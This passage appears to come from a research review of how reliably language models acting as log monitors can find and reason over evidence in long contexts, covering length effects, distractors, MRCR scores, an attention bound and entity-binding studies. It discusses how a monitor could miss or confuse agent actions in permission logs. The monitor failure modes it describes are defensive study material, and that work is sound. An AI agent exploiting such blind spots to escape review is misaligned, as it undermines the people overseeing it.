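The filler in that test was a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. Another version replaced the essays with blank space and put the facts directly before the question, so that adding filler no longer increased the distance between them. With 30,000 blank tokens in front, Llama's scores still fell by up to 20% and Mistral-7B's by up to 17%. A final version masked the filler, so the models could attend only to the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, each model's score fell by at least 7.9 percentage points on every task.

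One of the four tasks resembles a log. The model reads the values of 50 variables and must add three of them. With 30,000 masked tokens between the list and the question, Llama's accuracy dropped from 97% to 47% and Mistral's from 66% to 32%. The list always had 50 entries, so a growing number of similar items cannot explain the drop. Distance or length might still make 50 similar entries harder to tell apart, in which case the two causes would act together.

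Larger models were affected much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 kept a perfect score on the variable task with 30,000 blank tokens, and on grade-school mathematics GPT-4o lost 7 points while Gemini gained 6. The figures for Claude are harder to trust. Its results on the variable task exactly match its results on the coding task, which looks like a copying error, and its reported loss on MMLU is 67.6 points, compared with 1 and 4 for the other two models.

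Du and colleagues also tried shortening the input by having Mistral recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt containing only the recited text. On grade-school math problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could evidently find the facts in the long text, but it solved the problems better without that text in the prompt.

### Why masked text is a poor stand-in for length

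A model gives each token a position number. Masking hides the filler but leaves the numbering unchanged, so the model can attend only to a few facts at the start and a question some 30,000 positions later. Liu objects that such gaps never occur in training. A drop in performance after masking could therefore come from the gap, even if ordinary text of the same length would not cause one.

To test this, Liu first repeated the experiment on MMLU with two other models and reproduced the effect, with losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. Liu then applied the same masking to the secret-code task. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with neutral filler in view, but only 48% to 54% with the same filler masked. Masking therefore made the model much worse at a task that the filler itself had not affected. It did less harm to the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

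Blank space has a similar problem. With 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU scores were as follows.

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

The two fillers that Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting hurt performance the most here. There is a hint of this in their own results. On the coding task, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and 19.4 with visible blanks, although masking was supposed to be less distracting.

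But Liu goes too far in calling the masked condition the only remaining evidence that length alone does harm. Du and colleagues' main experiment used essays, which are visible text. Essays are less neutral than random words, but they contain no competing values for a list of variables, and Llama's accuracy on that list still fell by 59% within about 7,000 tokens. Liu's own MMLU runs with visible neutral text stop at 4,096 tokens, so they can't rule out such losses in longer inputs. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

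A monitor has to both retrieve facts and reason about them. Finding the line that withdrew agent-07's access is retrieval, and adding neutral text does little harm there if Liu's result carries over to larger models. Deciding whether a series of individually permitted steps adds up to a breach is reasoning, and it is still unclear how length affects that.

### When the question is worded differently

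Even for retrieval, how much a longer text hurts accuracy depends on how closely the question matches the evidence. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which popularised that term for the decline of models on long inputs, tested 18 models on finding one fact in a long text. The models did worse as the text grew, even when the added text had nothing to do with the fact. Chroma develops retrieval tools for AI applications, so it has some interest in this result.

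Liu's question repeats the wording of the evidence almost exactly. Chroma wrote eight versions of each fact, some closer to the question's wording than others. On short inputs, the better models found even the versions that were worded less like the question, but as the input grew, accuracy on those versions fell faster than on the closer ones.

The attention formula suggests why. In the invented example, evidence with a score of 10 received a 0.69 share of the attention among 10,000 filler items. If looser wording lowers its score to 7, its share falls to 0.10. An auditor's question about whether any agent "exceeded its authority" shares few words with a line that reads "wrote /payroll/march.csv", so neutral text may not be as harmless for that question as it was in Liu's test.

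Chroma also added one or four misleading sentences to the long text. The true sentence gave the best writing advice from a college classmate. One misleading sentence gave a professor's advice, which is a value that belongs to another entity. Another gave advice that the writer used to think was the best "but not anymore", which is a value that no longer holds. Unlike Liu's rival codes, these sentences leave only one right answer.

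A single misleading sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Because four sentences add almost nothing to the length of a long text, length cannot account for the difference. Some of the sentences lowered accuracy more than others, and these differences widened as the input grew. Length and misleading sentences therefore seem to compound each other's effects, which a study that varies only one of them would miss. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that they could not find an answer, whereas GPT models often gave a confident wrong one.

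In most newer comparisons at matched length, content appears to be the larger cause. In *MUDDLE* (2026), adding random documents barely changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy, while adding documents of the same length on the question's topic lowered it. The effect was small and varied between models. *Back to the Question* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks with images. Replacing five distracting images with black ones of the same size showed that the images' content accounted for 69% to 81% of the lost accuracy, and the added length accounted for the rest.

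Even with distractors removed, though, a weak model can still fail most of the questions on a real test. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, scored 0.196 on a test of reasoning over long texts. It scored 0.279 when three quarters of the text was removed and all the evidence was kept. The cut reduced both length and distractors, so the gain can't be attributed to either one alone. Larger models already scored near the maximum on the full text, so they had little room to improve.

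### Evidence that lies far apart

All these tests put the answer in one place, or nearly so. An audit question often needs several lines, and the distance between them might matter as well. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, gathered 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and located the evidence for each. They define its dispersion as

```
dispersion = irrelevant text between the first and last piece of evidence
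             / all irrelevant text
```

If a question about agent-07's 14:10 write can be answered from the last two lines of the log, its dispersion is 0, because those lines are adjacent. If the auditor also wants to know what access agent-07 had before, the answer also requires the 09:03 line. Five of the log's other eleven lines lie between these three, so the dispersion, counted in lines, is 5/11, or about 0.45.

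The researchers gave the questions to four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and estimated how much lower the score was for a long document (the 75th percentile of length within each task) than for a short one (the 25th percentile). The score was 1.13 points lower for questions with low dispersion and 2.01 points lower for those with high dispersion. The gap was also larger when the evidence took up a larger share of the text, at 1.64 points compared with 0.75 when it took up a small share.

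Qin and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline for dispersed evidence and relative stability for localised evidence, but that wording is too strong for a decline of two points against one. The differences are small, though unlikely to be chance. They are also correlations among existing questions, and nobody counted how many passages in each document resembled the evidence. Documents with widely scattered evidence may contain more near-matches between the pieces.

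### Where the kind of filler made little difference

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested current models on questions that require following a chain of citations. The context describes scientific papers and lists which ones cite which. The model must determine whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another, choose the connected paper from a list, or count all the papers that a given one connects to. The papers appeared in or after April 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not answer from memory.

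The experiment filled the rest of the context with one of five kinds of text: source code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages, or more networks of papers in the same format. The extra networks made no clear difference, although they should have been the hardest filler if similar items mattered most. Across the five kinds, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 41% and 50%, and the open model Qwen3.5-35B's stayed between 38% and 46%. Gemini 3.8 Flash varied more, from 72% to 88%, but mainly because it did better with essays than with code or Wikipedia.

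Length had no clear effect either. As the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, which could be chance. Each length had at most 100 questions, so a difference of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The result conflicts less with the evidence for interference than it first appears to. Every question, whatever its filler, already came with at least two separate networks of 100 to 250 papers each, so every version contained competitors in the same format. The extra networks also shared no papers with the one the question was about, so they gave no paper a competing list of references. In this they resembled Liu's sentences about mountains, which also did little harm. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-35B also failed every counting question, about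 a third of the total, which left less room for filler to lower their scores.

More steps did lower accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen models were right 63% to 66% of the time when the connecting chain had four papers and 39% to 48% of the time when it had eight. With 16 or more papers, they answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question, which was no better than guessing.

Tran and Saparov suspected that these models stopped searching too early. Each of their multiple-choice questions had a connected paper among its options, and they added the option that none of the papers was connected. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 68% to 14% and Qwen3.5-35B's from 72% to 15%, and both models wrote about half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. A monitor faces the same kind of question when it checks whether a payroll file reached agent-11 through other agents. If it stopped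 searching before it found the connection, it would clear agent-11 by mistake, even though it hadn't confused agent-11 with another agent.

### Finding the second of several poems

The best-known public test of telling similar items apart is MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, among others, and receives a different text each time. It then has to reproduce one of those texts. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a page that ranks models on one version, gives the example of asking for the second poem about tapirs. A very short conversation might contain these requests:

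| Order | What the user asked for |
|---|---|
| 1 | a poem about tapirs |
| 2 | a letter about bicycles |
| 3 | a poem about tapirs |
| 4 | a poem about rivers |
| 5 | a poem about tapirs |

The right answer is the text written for the third request. The first and last poems about tapirs are competing values for the same key, and the poem about rivers is a weaker competitor. Developers call each repeated item a needle, so this example has three. The published versions have two, four or eight. MRCR always has one right answer, unlike Liu's task, because the question specifies which poem to return. The right answer can also be a text from the middle of the series, which doesn't happen in the update tests, so the model also has to keep count.

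OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores on the eight-needle version at two lengths. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%, a drop of nearly 18 points even though the number of needles stayed at eight. Length may have caused that drop, but longer conversations also contain more requests, and some of the added ones may resemble the one the model is asked about.

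OpenAI's table leaves the MRCR scores blank for its competitors, Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports long-context results on a different test, GraphWalks, in which the model searches a network of random labels that fills the context. Mythos 5 scored 91.1% on the harder GraphWalks task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4% at a million. Chroma points out that longer versions of GraphWalks use a larger network, so the task itself gets harder as the context gets longer.

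The figures for earlier Claude models come from secondary sites. CodingFleet, a site on AI coding tools, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on eight needles at a million tokens. Aigazine, a news site, reports 78.3%, up from about 18.5% for an earlier version. Both sites report a large improvement, and the two-point gap between their figures could come from different settings. CodingFleet lists only 32.2% for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attributes the drop to "calibration reasons", which it doesn't explain.

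A fall of that size within a few months does not necessarily mean that the model got worse at handling long texts. CodingFleet reports that Opus 4.6 scored roughly 40% on GraphWalks at a million tokens, while Anthropic reports 68.1% for Opus 4.8, the release after Opus 4.7. If both figures are right, Claude models improved on one long-context test during a period when one of them did much worse on another, so a single benchmark is a weak basis for choosing a monitor.

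For comparison at a shorter length, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the page for a family of open models, covers eight needles at 128,000 tokens. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 66.4%, a middle-sized one with 12 billion parameters 43.4%, and the smallest 19.1%. The main eight-needle results are these:

| Model | Length in tokens | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 256,000–512,000 | 100.0% | OpenAI |
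| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000–1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 256,000–512,000 | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000–1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 million | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 78.3% | Aigazine |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 million | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 1 million | 26.3% | CodingFleet |
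| Gemma 4 31B | 128,000 | 66.4% | Google DeepMind |

The rows do not make a fair ranking. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing MRCR scores from different sources, partly because OpenAI runs its models at a very high reasoning effort. Within OpenAI's own results, though, GPT-6 Astra scores much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at the lengths where earlier models scored lowest. The comparison leaves out the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

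### Eight needles and no more

The most useful figures on interference would compare one model's scores at one length with two, four and eight needles. *Long Context Benchmarks* notes that the main laboratories use the eight-needle version as their standard, so such figures are scarce. The two-needle results on LLM Stats are for older models. GPT-5 scored 95.2% at 128,000 tokens. MiniMax M1 40K, an open model, scored 76.1% at that length and 58.6% at a million, but this drop again shows the effect of length, because the number of needles did not change.

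Eight is also a small number. A busy agent's status can change eight times in a morning, and Wang and Sun's longest streams had 400 values for each key. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is good evidence that a leading model can find one of eight similar texts in a very long conversation. But MRCR has no version with forty or four hundred, so it can't show whether the newest models still have the steep decline that older models had in the update tests.

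## Why more competitors should mean more errors: the theory

Recall tests measure accuracy only for the numbers of similar items that researchers tried, while a mathematical argument can cover any number. Ghaffari and colleagues argue that accuracy must eventually fall as the number of competitors grows, unless the evidence's lead over them also grows.

The argument starts from the fact that the tallest of a thousand randomly chosen people is usually taller than the tallest of ten, even when both groups have the same average height. Suppose a model gives each competing line in a log an attention score that varies randomly around an average, while the right line's score has a fixed maximum. The highest score among ten competitors will probably stay below that maximum, but with enough competitors, at least one will almost certainly exceed it.

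### The bound and its proof

Ghaffari and colleagues express this as an upper limit on accuracy:

```
A_N ≤ a0 + (1 − a0) · Φ(b/σ)^N

where b = γ + τ · ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)
```

- A_N is the model's accuracy with N competitors.
- ρ is the smallest attention mass on the evidence that still lets the model use it.
- a0 is the highest accuracy the model can have when the attention mass is below ρ, for example by guessing.
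- γ is the highest score the evidence can reach, counted from the competitors' average score.
- σ is the standard deviation of the competitors' scores, a measure of how widely they vary.
- τ is the temperature, a number that divides every score before softmax. A lower temperature makes attention sharper.
- b is the score at which a single competitor can push the attention mass down to ρ.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve lands less than x standard deviations above the average.

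If ρ is 0.5, b equals γ, because a competitor takes half of the attention as soon as it matches the evidence's score.

The proof has two cases. In the first, at least one competitor scores b or higher. That competitor alone would limit the evidence's share to at most ρ, and the others can only reduce it further, so the model is right at most a fraction a0 of the time. In the second, every competitor scores below b, and the proof uses the most favorable assumption, that the model always answers correctly. One competitor scores below b with probability Φ(b/σ), so if the scores are independent, all N do with probability Φ(b/σ)^N. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the bound.

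For example, let a0 be 0 and let b be three standard deviations above the average competitor. One competitor then stays below b 99.865% of the time, but 100 competitors all stay below it only 87% of the time, and 1,000 only 26%. The table gives the ceiling on accuracy for three values of b/σ.

| b/σ | 100 competitors | 300 competitors | 1,000 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
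| 3 | 87% | 67% | 26% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 96.9% |

The ceiling depends heavily on b/σ, which the theory doesn't supply for any real model. *ZenMargin* (2026) gives a hint that leads can be small. It reports score gaps in two models with about 3 billion parameters, on the heads that gave the right text more than a fifth of their attention. In 75% to 88% of cases, the right text led the distractors by less than one point or trailed them. These gaps are in points rather than standard deviations, so they can't go straight into the formula.

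### How fast the lead must grow

The chance that one draw from a bell curve exceeds x standard deviations shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). To keep the ceiling on the error rate constant as the number of competitors, N, grows, that chance must shrink in proportion to 1/N. This makes x²/2 about equal to ln N, so the evidence's lead must grow roughly as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the curve's standard deviation.

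That growth is slow. For a ceiling of 90%, b must be 3.07 standard deviations above the average with 100 competitors, 3.71 with 1,000 and 5.19 with a million. Increasing the number of competitors 10,000-fold, from 100 to a million, therefore raises the required lead by only 69%.

However, the proof accounts for only the strongest competitor, so the bound is too loose when many weaker ones add up. Suppose σ and τ are 1, ρ is 0.5, and the evidence scores 3.7 among 1,000 competitors. The bound allows an accuracy of 90%. But the competitors together contribute about 1,650 to the softmax total and the evidence only about 40, so the evidence's share is 0.02, far below ρ. The evidence would need a score of about 7.4 to keep half of the attention. This required score grows with ln N itself, which is the stricter rule in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*.

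Both effects seem to occur in practice. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document that answers a query. On one set of web searches, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Yet individual heads ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so the right document sometimes outweighed each competitor but not all of them combined.

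The researchers also tested a conventional search model, which scores each document separately and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't use a softmax, so weak competitors can't collectively reduce the right document's share, but its accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. The likely cause is the one in the bound, that some competitor outscored the right document. The larger collections also contained far more of the near-misses that the researchers had picked for each query. There were about 24 per query at 10,000 documents and, judging from the sampling method, roughly one for every four queries at 500.

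Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, observed a milder version in four ordinary models. They kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background text. The fact dropped in the attention ranking and lost attention mass, and the right answer became less probable in all four models. The background text increased both length and competition, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

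### Which competitors count

N in the bound is the number of effective competitors, not the number of tokens or lines. A competitor counts as effective if it is likely enough to score close to the evidence, but Ghaffari and colleagues don't specify how likely, so nobody can work out N by reading a log.

They did show how much the choice of competitors matters. They hid a secret code among other sentences and asked Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, to find it. The model was always right with up to 400 sentences of unrelated filler, and with up to 100 sentences that gave codes in the same format under another label, such as "backup code". Then they added decoys that copied the secret code's sentence exactly except for the number. Among 50 surrounding sentences, one such decoy lowered accuracy to 67%, two to 33% and five to 7%.

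Those last figures have the same weakness as Liu's task, because nothing in the text made one code more correct than another. A random guess would be right 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. The result for "backup code" is more useful because that question had only one right answer.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, offer a more exact way to count. For every distance t below the top score, they count the items within that distance, and then take the largest value of

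```
ln(number of items within t of the top) / t
```

This value indicates how sharp attention must be to single out the top item. The scores don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve. Five rivals scoring half a point below the evidence give ln 6 / 0.5, or about 3.6, while 68,000 filler items scoring ten points below it give about 1.1. In the invented example of attention shares, each group left the evidence with about a quarter of the attention. Doubling every score would raise the evidence's share to nearly 1 among the filler, but only to 0.35 among the rivals.

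Sharper attention can therefore filter out filler much more easily than close rivals. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise concludes that attention over very long texts depends on the few items closest to the query, and hardly on the bulk of the text.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The proof assumes that competitors' scores are independent draws from one bell curve. Ghaffari and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B by measuring how much attention each of 20, 50 or 100 competing sentences received. They rejected a bell curve for Gemma at all three counts, and independence for both models at 100 sentences.

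They then compared the highest attention value, on a logarithmic scale and in standardised units, with √(2 ln N). The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the average highest of N draws from a true bell curve.

| Competing sentences | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | √(2 ln N) | True bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.45 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 4.18 | 2.63 | 2.80 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 2.96 | 3.04 | 2.51 |

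Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that the theory gets the order of magnitude right. But √(2 ln N) is accurate only for very large N, and at these sizes it overstates the highest draw expected from a bell curve. All six measured values exceed the correct expected value, so unusually strong competitors were more common than the theory assumes. In Gemma, the highest value also fell when the number of sentences doubled from 50 to 100, though it should have risen under the theory.

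Dependence between scores may matter more in a log, because one program writes every line to the same pattern. If a question resembles one permission line, it resembles all of them, and their scores will tend to rise and fall together. A hundred such lines behave like fewer than a hundred independent draws. Errors would then cluster on particular questions rather than spread evenly.

The bound also assumes that the answer depends on a single item. An auditor who asks whether agent-07 changed a payroll file after losing access needs both the 11:30 line and the 14:10 line. If the model had at most an 87% chance of finding each line, and the two were independent, it would have at most a 76% chance of finding both. But if a fact appears in several places in the log, the model has several chances to find it.

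The third assumption, a single attention step, is the least realistic. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, so a later layer can search again among the candidates an earlier one picked out. A model that writes out its reasoning can also copy the candidate lines and compare them. A failure in one head therefore need not lead to a wrong answer, although the proof assumes it does.

### Earlier proofs that attention spreads out

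The bound has precedents in older proofs about softmax. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that changing one symbol of a transformer's input changes its output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the input. (Most current language models are transformers.) In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) examined what this means for the simple task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones begins with a one.

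In the simplest network analysed, the first symbol's score is higher than every other symbol's by c. In a string of n symbols, the others can together outweigh the first unless c is greater than about ln n. A string of 1,000 symbols therefore requires a lead of about 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a string of ten. Networks trained on strings of up to ten symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000.

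Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a more general result. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, and the temperature is 1, no item can receive a share greater than

```
e^δ / n
```

The top item contributes at most e^δ times as much to the total as any other item, so with n items its share is at most e^δ/n. In any transformer with a finite vocabulary and a temperature above zero, δ has a proven fixed limit. Every item's share must therefore approach zero as the text grows.

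How soon this happens depends on δ. When Gemma 2B read a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average δ across its heads was 5.69. At that length, a head with the average δ can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention. But the largest δ was 14.78, and at that value the limit would have no effect until the text reached 2.6 million tokens. If retrieval depends on a few very sharp heads, the theorem does little to limit it in texts of the length that models read today.

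Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. They then sharpened its attention on larger sets by lowering the temperature, but this raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%. The small gain suggests that the network had often given the highest score to the wrong item, which sharpening cannot correct. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) points to the same cause in a similar network. Among thousands of items, the gaps between neighbouring values are smaller than the small errors that training leaves in the scores.

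### Models whose lead grows

All these results hold only while the evidence's lead in attention score stays limited. Chiang and Cholak removed that limit by multiplying every attention score by ln n, which made the lead grow with the length of the string. Their networks then learned the first-symbol task perfectly at every training length. *Attention at Absolute Zero* describes a task on tables of cards in which the best fixed temperature for 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards. A temperature that decreased with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tried, up to 364 cards.

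Developers can build such scaling into a model, as *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes, and some already do. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in a simplified model that ln n is the right rate, because weaker scaling makes all the tokens too similar and stronger scaling stops them from exchanging information. They say this justifies the scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context length. Hayase and Karakida find no universal rate, since the right one depends on how many competitors score close to the top. For one Qwen model on long texts, scaling stronger than ln n worked best.

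Gollapudi and colleagues combined scaling by ln N with a limit on how many documents the model attends to at once. With 10,000 documents, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 20.0%, about the same as the conventional search model. In many of the remaining errors, a competitor probably scored higher than the correct document, so multiplying all the scores would widen the gap.

### Comparing the formula with accuracy curves

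The upper limit on accuracy gives the fewest errors a model could make if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't predict how many the model will make. With a0 at 0 and b/σ fixed, doubling the number of competitors squares the limit, so a limit of 80% falls to 64% after one doubling and 41% after two.

The results of Wang and Sun's update test don't fit this shape. GPT-4.1 scored 82% when each key had 12 values, 11 of them outdated, and 25% when each had 400. If all outdated values competed equally, a score of 25% against 399 of them would imply a ceiling of at least 96% against 11, so the formula leaves most of the errors at 12 values unexplained. Perhaps the values just before the latest one compete much more strongly than older ones, so the effective number of competitors grows more slowly than the number of updates. The model also had to report 46 keys at once, which may have caused errors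 unrelated to N.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested the decline themselves on GPT-4o. They hid one fact in a passage from a novel, along with several decoys that stated other values in similar wording, and lengthened the passage from 100 to 1,000 sentences. GPT-4o was right in all ten trials at 100 sentences and in eight of ten at each of the three longer lengths. Every wrong answer was one of the decoy values.

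This is weak evidence for a decline. If six failures in forty trials fell at random, all six would land in the three longer passages about 15% of the time. The levelling off at 80% is also a problem for the formula, which predicts that accuracy keeps falling towards a0. To fit the curve, Ghaffari and colleagues had to set a0 to 0.777. That would mean a model that had lost track of the evidence could still pick the right value from several decoys more than three times in four.

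The more likely explanation is that N in this test was mostly the number of ordinary sentences from the novel. The paper doesn't report that longer passages contained more decoys. If the number of decoys stayed about the same, so did the effective number of competitors, and the theory gives no reason to expect accuracy to fall.

Even when the number of strong competitors grows, the loss of accuracy can level off. Gao and colleagues kept contexts at 128,000 tokens and replaced filler sentences with passages on the topic of the question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of those passages caused 58% of the total loss of accuracy on one set of questions. The attention formula accounts for this. If every competitor has the same score as the evidence, the first reduces the evidence's share of attention to one half, the second reduces it to one third, and the tenth reduces it only from 0.10 to 0.09.

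### Three hundred records of equal length

In the second main test by Ghaffari and colleagues, every context held 300 records in about 20,000 tokens. One record answered the question, such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon, a character from *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Only the content of the other 299 records changed. The table shows how many of the usable answers were correct.

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
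|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 51 of 51 | 60 of 60 |
| Other kinds of fact from the same fictional world | 36 of 36 | 60 of 60 |
| Same sentence pattern, different characters | 32 of 36 | 58 of 60 |
| Same pattern, characters with the same surname | 32 of 32 | 59 of 60 |

Records in the same format lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy the most, to 0.889. This was the only statistically significant drop, and its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percentage points. Records about other Baratheons had almost no effect on accuracy, although they had the same format and also shared a surname with the right answer. If similarity raises a competitor's score, these records should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

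Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name was enough to tell the characters apart, but first names also differed in the version that caused more errors. Chance is a simpler explanation. For GPT-4.1, the results for the two versions differ by one answer. For Claude, if the four errors had been randomly distributed among the 68 answers in both versions, all four would have been in the same-format version about 7% of the time. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, and the lost answers may not have been typical. A third model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, returned too few usable answers to compare the versions.

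The drop for same-format records seems to contradict Liu, who found that format alone made almost no difference. Neither experiment gave the queried item a second value in these conditions, but Liu's shortest contexts held only about forty same-format sentences, compared with 299 records in this test. Claude also had to write out the answer and cite the record, while Liu's models only had to complete a sentence.

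The bound shows that the two results could both be right. If 299 same-format competitors lower accuracy to 88.9%, and each contributes equally and independently, then 40 of them would lower it only to about 98%, which is within the 97% to 100% that Liu measured without rival values. So a weak effect for each record could go unnoticed in a short log and still matter in one with hundreds of agents. The surname result is little reassurance about such a log, because Stannis and Robert Baratheon have different first names, while agent-05 and agent-07 differ by only one digit.

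## Inside the model: how entities are tied to their attributes

Ghaffari and colleagues' bound takes attention scores as given, so it doesn't explain how a model comes to score agent-07's line above agent-05's when the question is about agent-07. Researchers study this by changing the numbers a model computes while it reads and seeing what happens to its answer. This requires full access to the model, so almost all of the work uses open models and short, artificial lists.

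### Swapping activations between two prompts

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its *activation*, which later layers use. The activation of "write" in agent-07's line might hold the word's meaning, the agent it applies to, its place in the log, or all three, but nobody can tell which by looking at the numbers.

In an experiment called activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt and save the activation of a token. They then run the model on a second prompt, replace the activation at the matching place with the saved one, and let the model finish. If the answer changes, the activation held something that the answer depends on.

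Feng and Steinhardt copied activations between prompts. In their example, one prompt puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Suppose a second prompt puts Carol in the capital of Italy and Dave in the capital of Japan. Copying the activation of "Italy" over that of "France" makes the model place Alice in Rome, while Bob stays in Bangkok. If the activation of "Italy" were tied to Carol by name, the model could not have assigned Italy to Alice. The activation seems to hold a more abstract label that the first pair has in both prompts.

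Feng and Steinhardt concluded that the model writes the same abstract label, which they call a *binding ID*, into the activations of both an entity and its attribute. To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the attribute with the same ID as Alice. They also tested whether the label was just the token's position in the text. They changed the position numbers that the model assigns to tokens, so that Alice and Bob in effect traded places. The answers hardly changed, which suggests that the label is not the token's position.

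Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the model simply adds the numbers for the ID to the numbers for the content. If it does, averaging the difference between the second and first pairs' numbers over many prompts should cancel out the content and leave the difference between their IDs. Adding this difference to the first country's numbers and subtracting it from the second's should exchange the two IDs. LLaMA-30B, the model in most of their tests, answered at least 99% of the questions correctly before the exchange and at most 3% after it, because it now matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. When they exchanged the people's IDs as well, the original pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

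LLaMA-13B's accuracy also depended on the distance between IDs. The model reliably distinguished two pairs when the researchers gave them IDs that were far apart, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between two people, when the IDs were nearly the same. This suggests one way a model could confuse entities, but the tests used only two or three pairs, so they could not show whether IDs get closer together in a longer list.

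### The label follows the order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the labels mostly encode the order in which entities are listed. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, beginning with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. In the middle layers, the boxes' activations lined up in list order along a single direction. They then moved Box Z's activation along that direction in equal steps and asked the model after each step what Box Z contained.

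| Steps added | Next item in the list | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

At the third step the model repeated the map and skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that the direction is continuous and each place in the list takes up a stretch of it, so steps of equal size can land in the same stretch twice or skip the next one. A slightly wrong label therefore still leads to a real item from the list, typically a nearby one. In a permissions log, such an error would be a cross-key intrusion.

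To separate a box's order in the list from its position in the text, Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the list. This moved every box to a later token without changing its rank. The direction still tracked rank closely and barely tracked token position.

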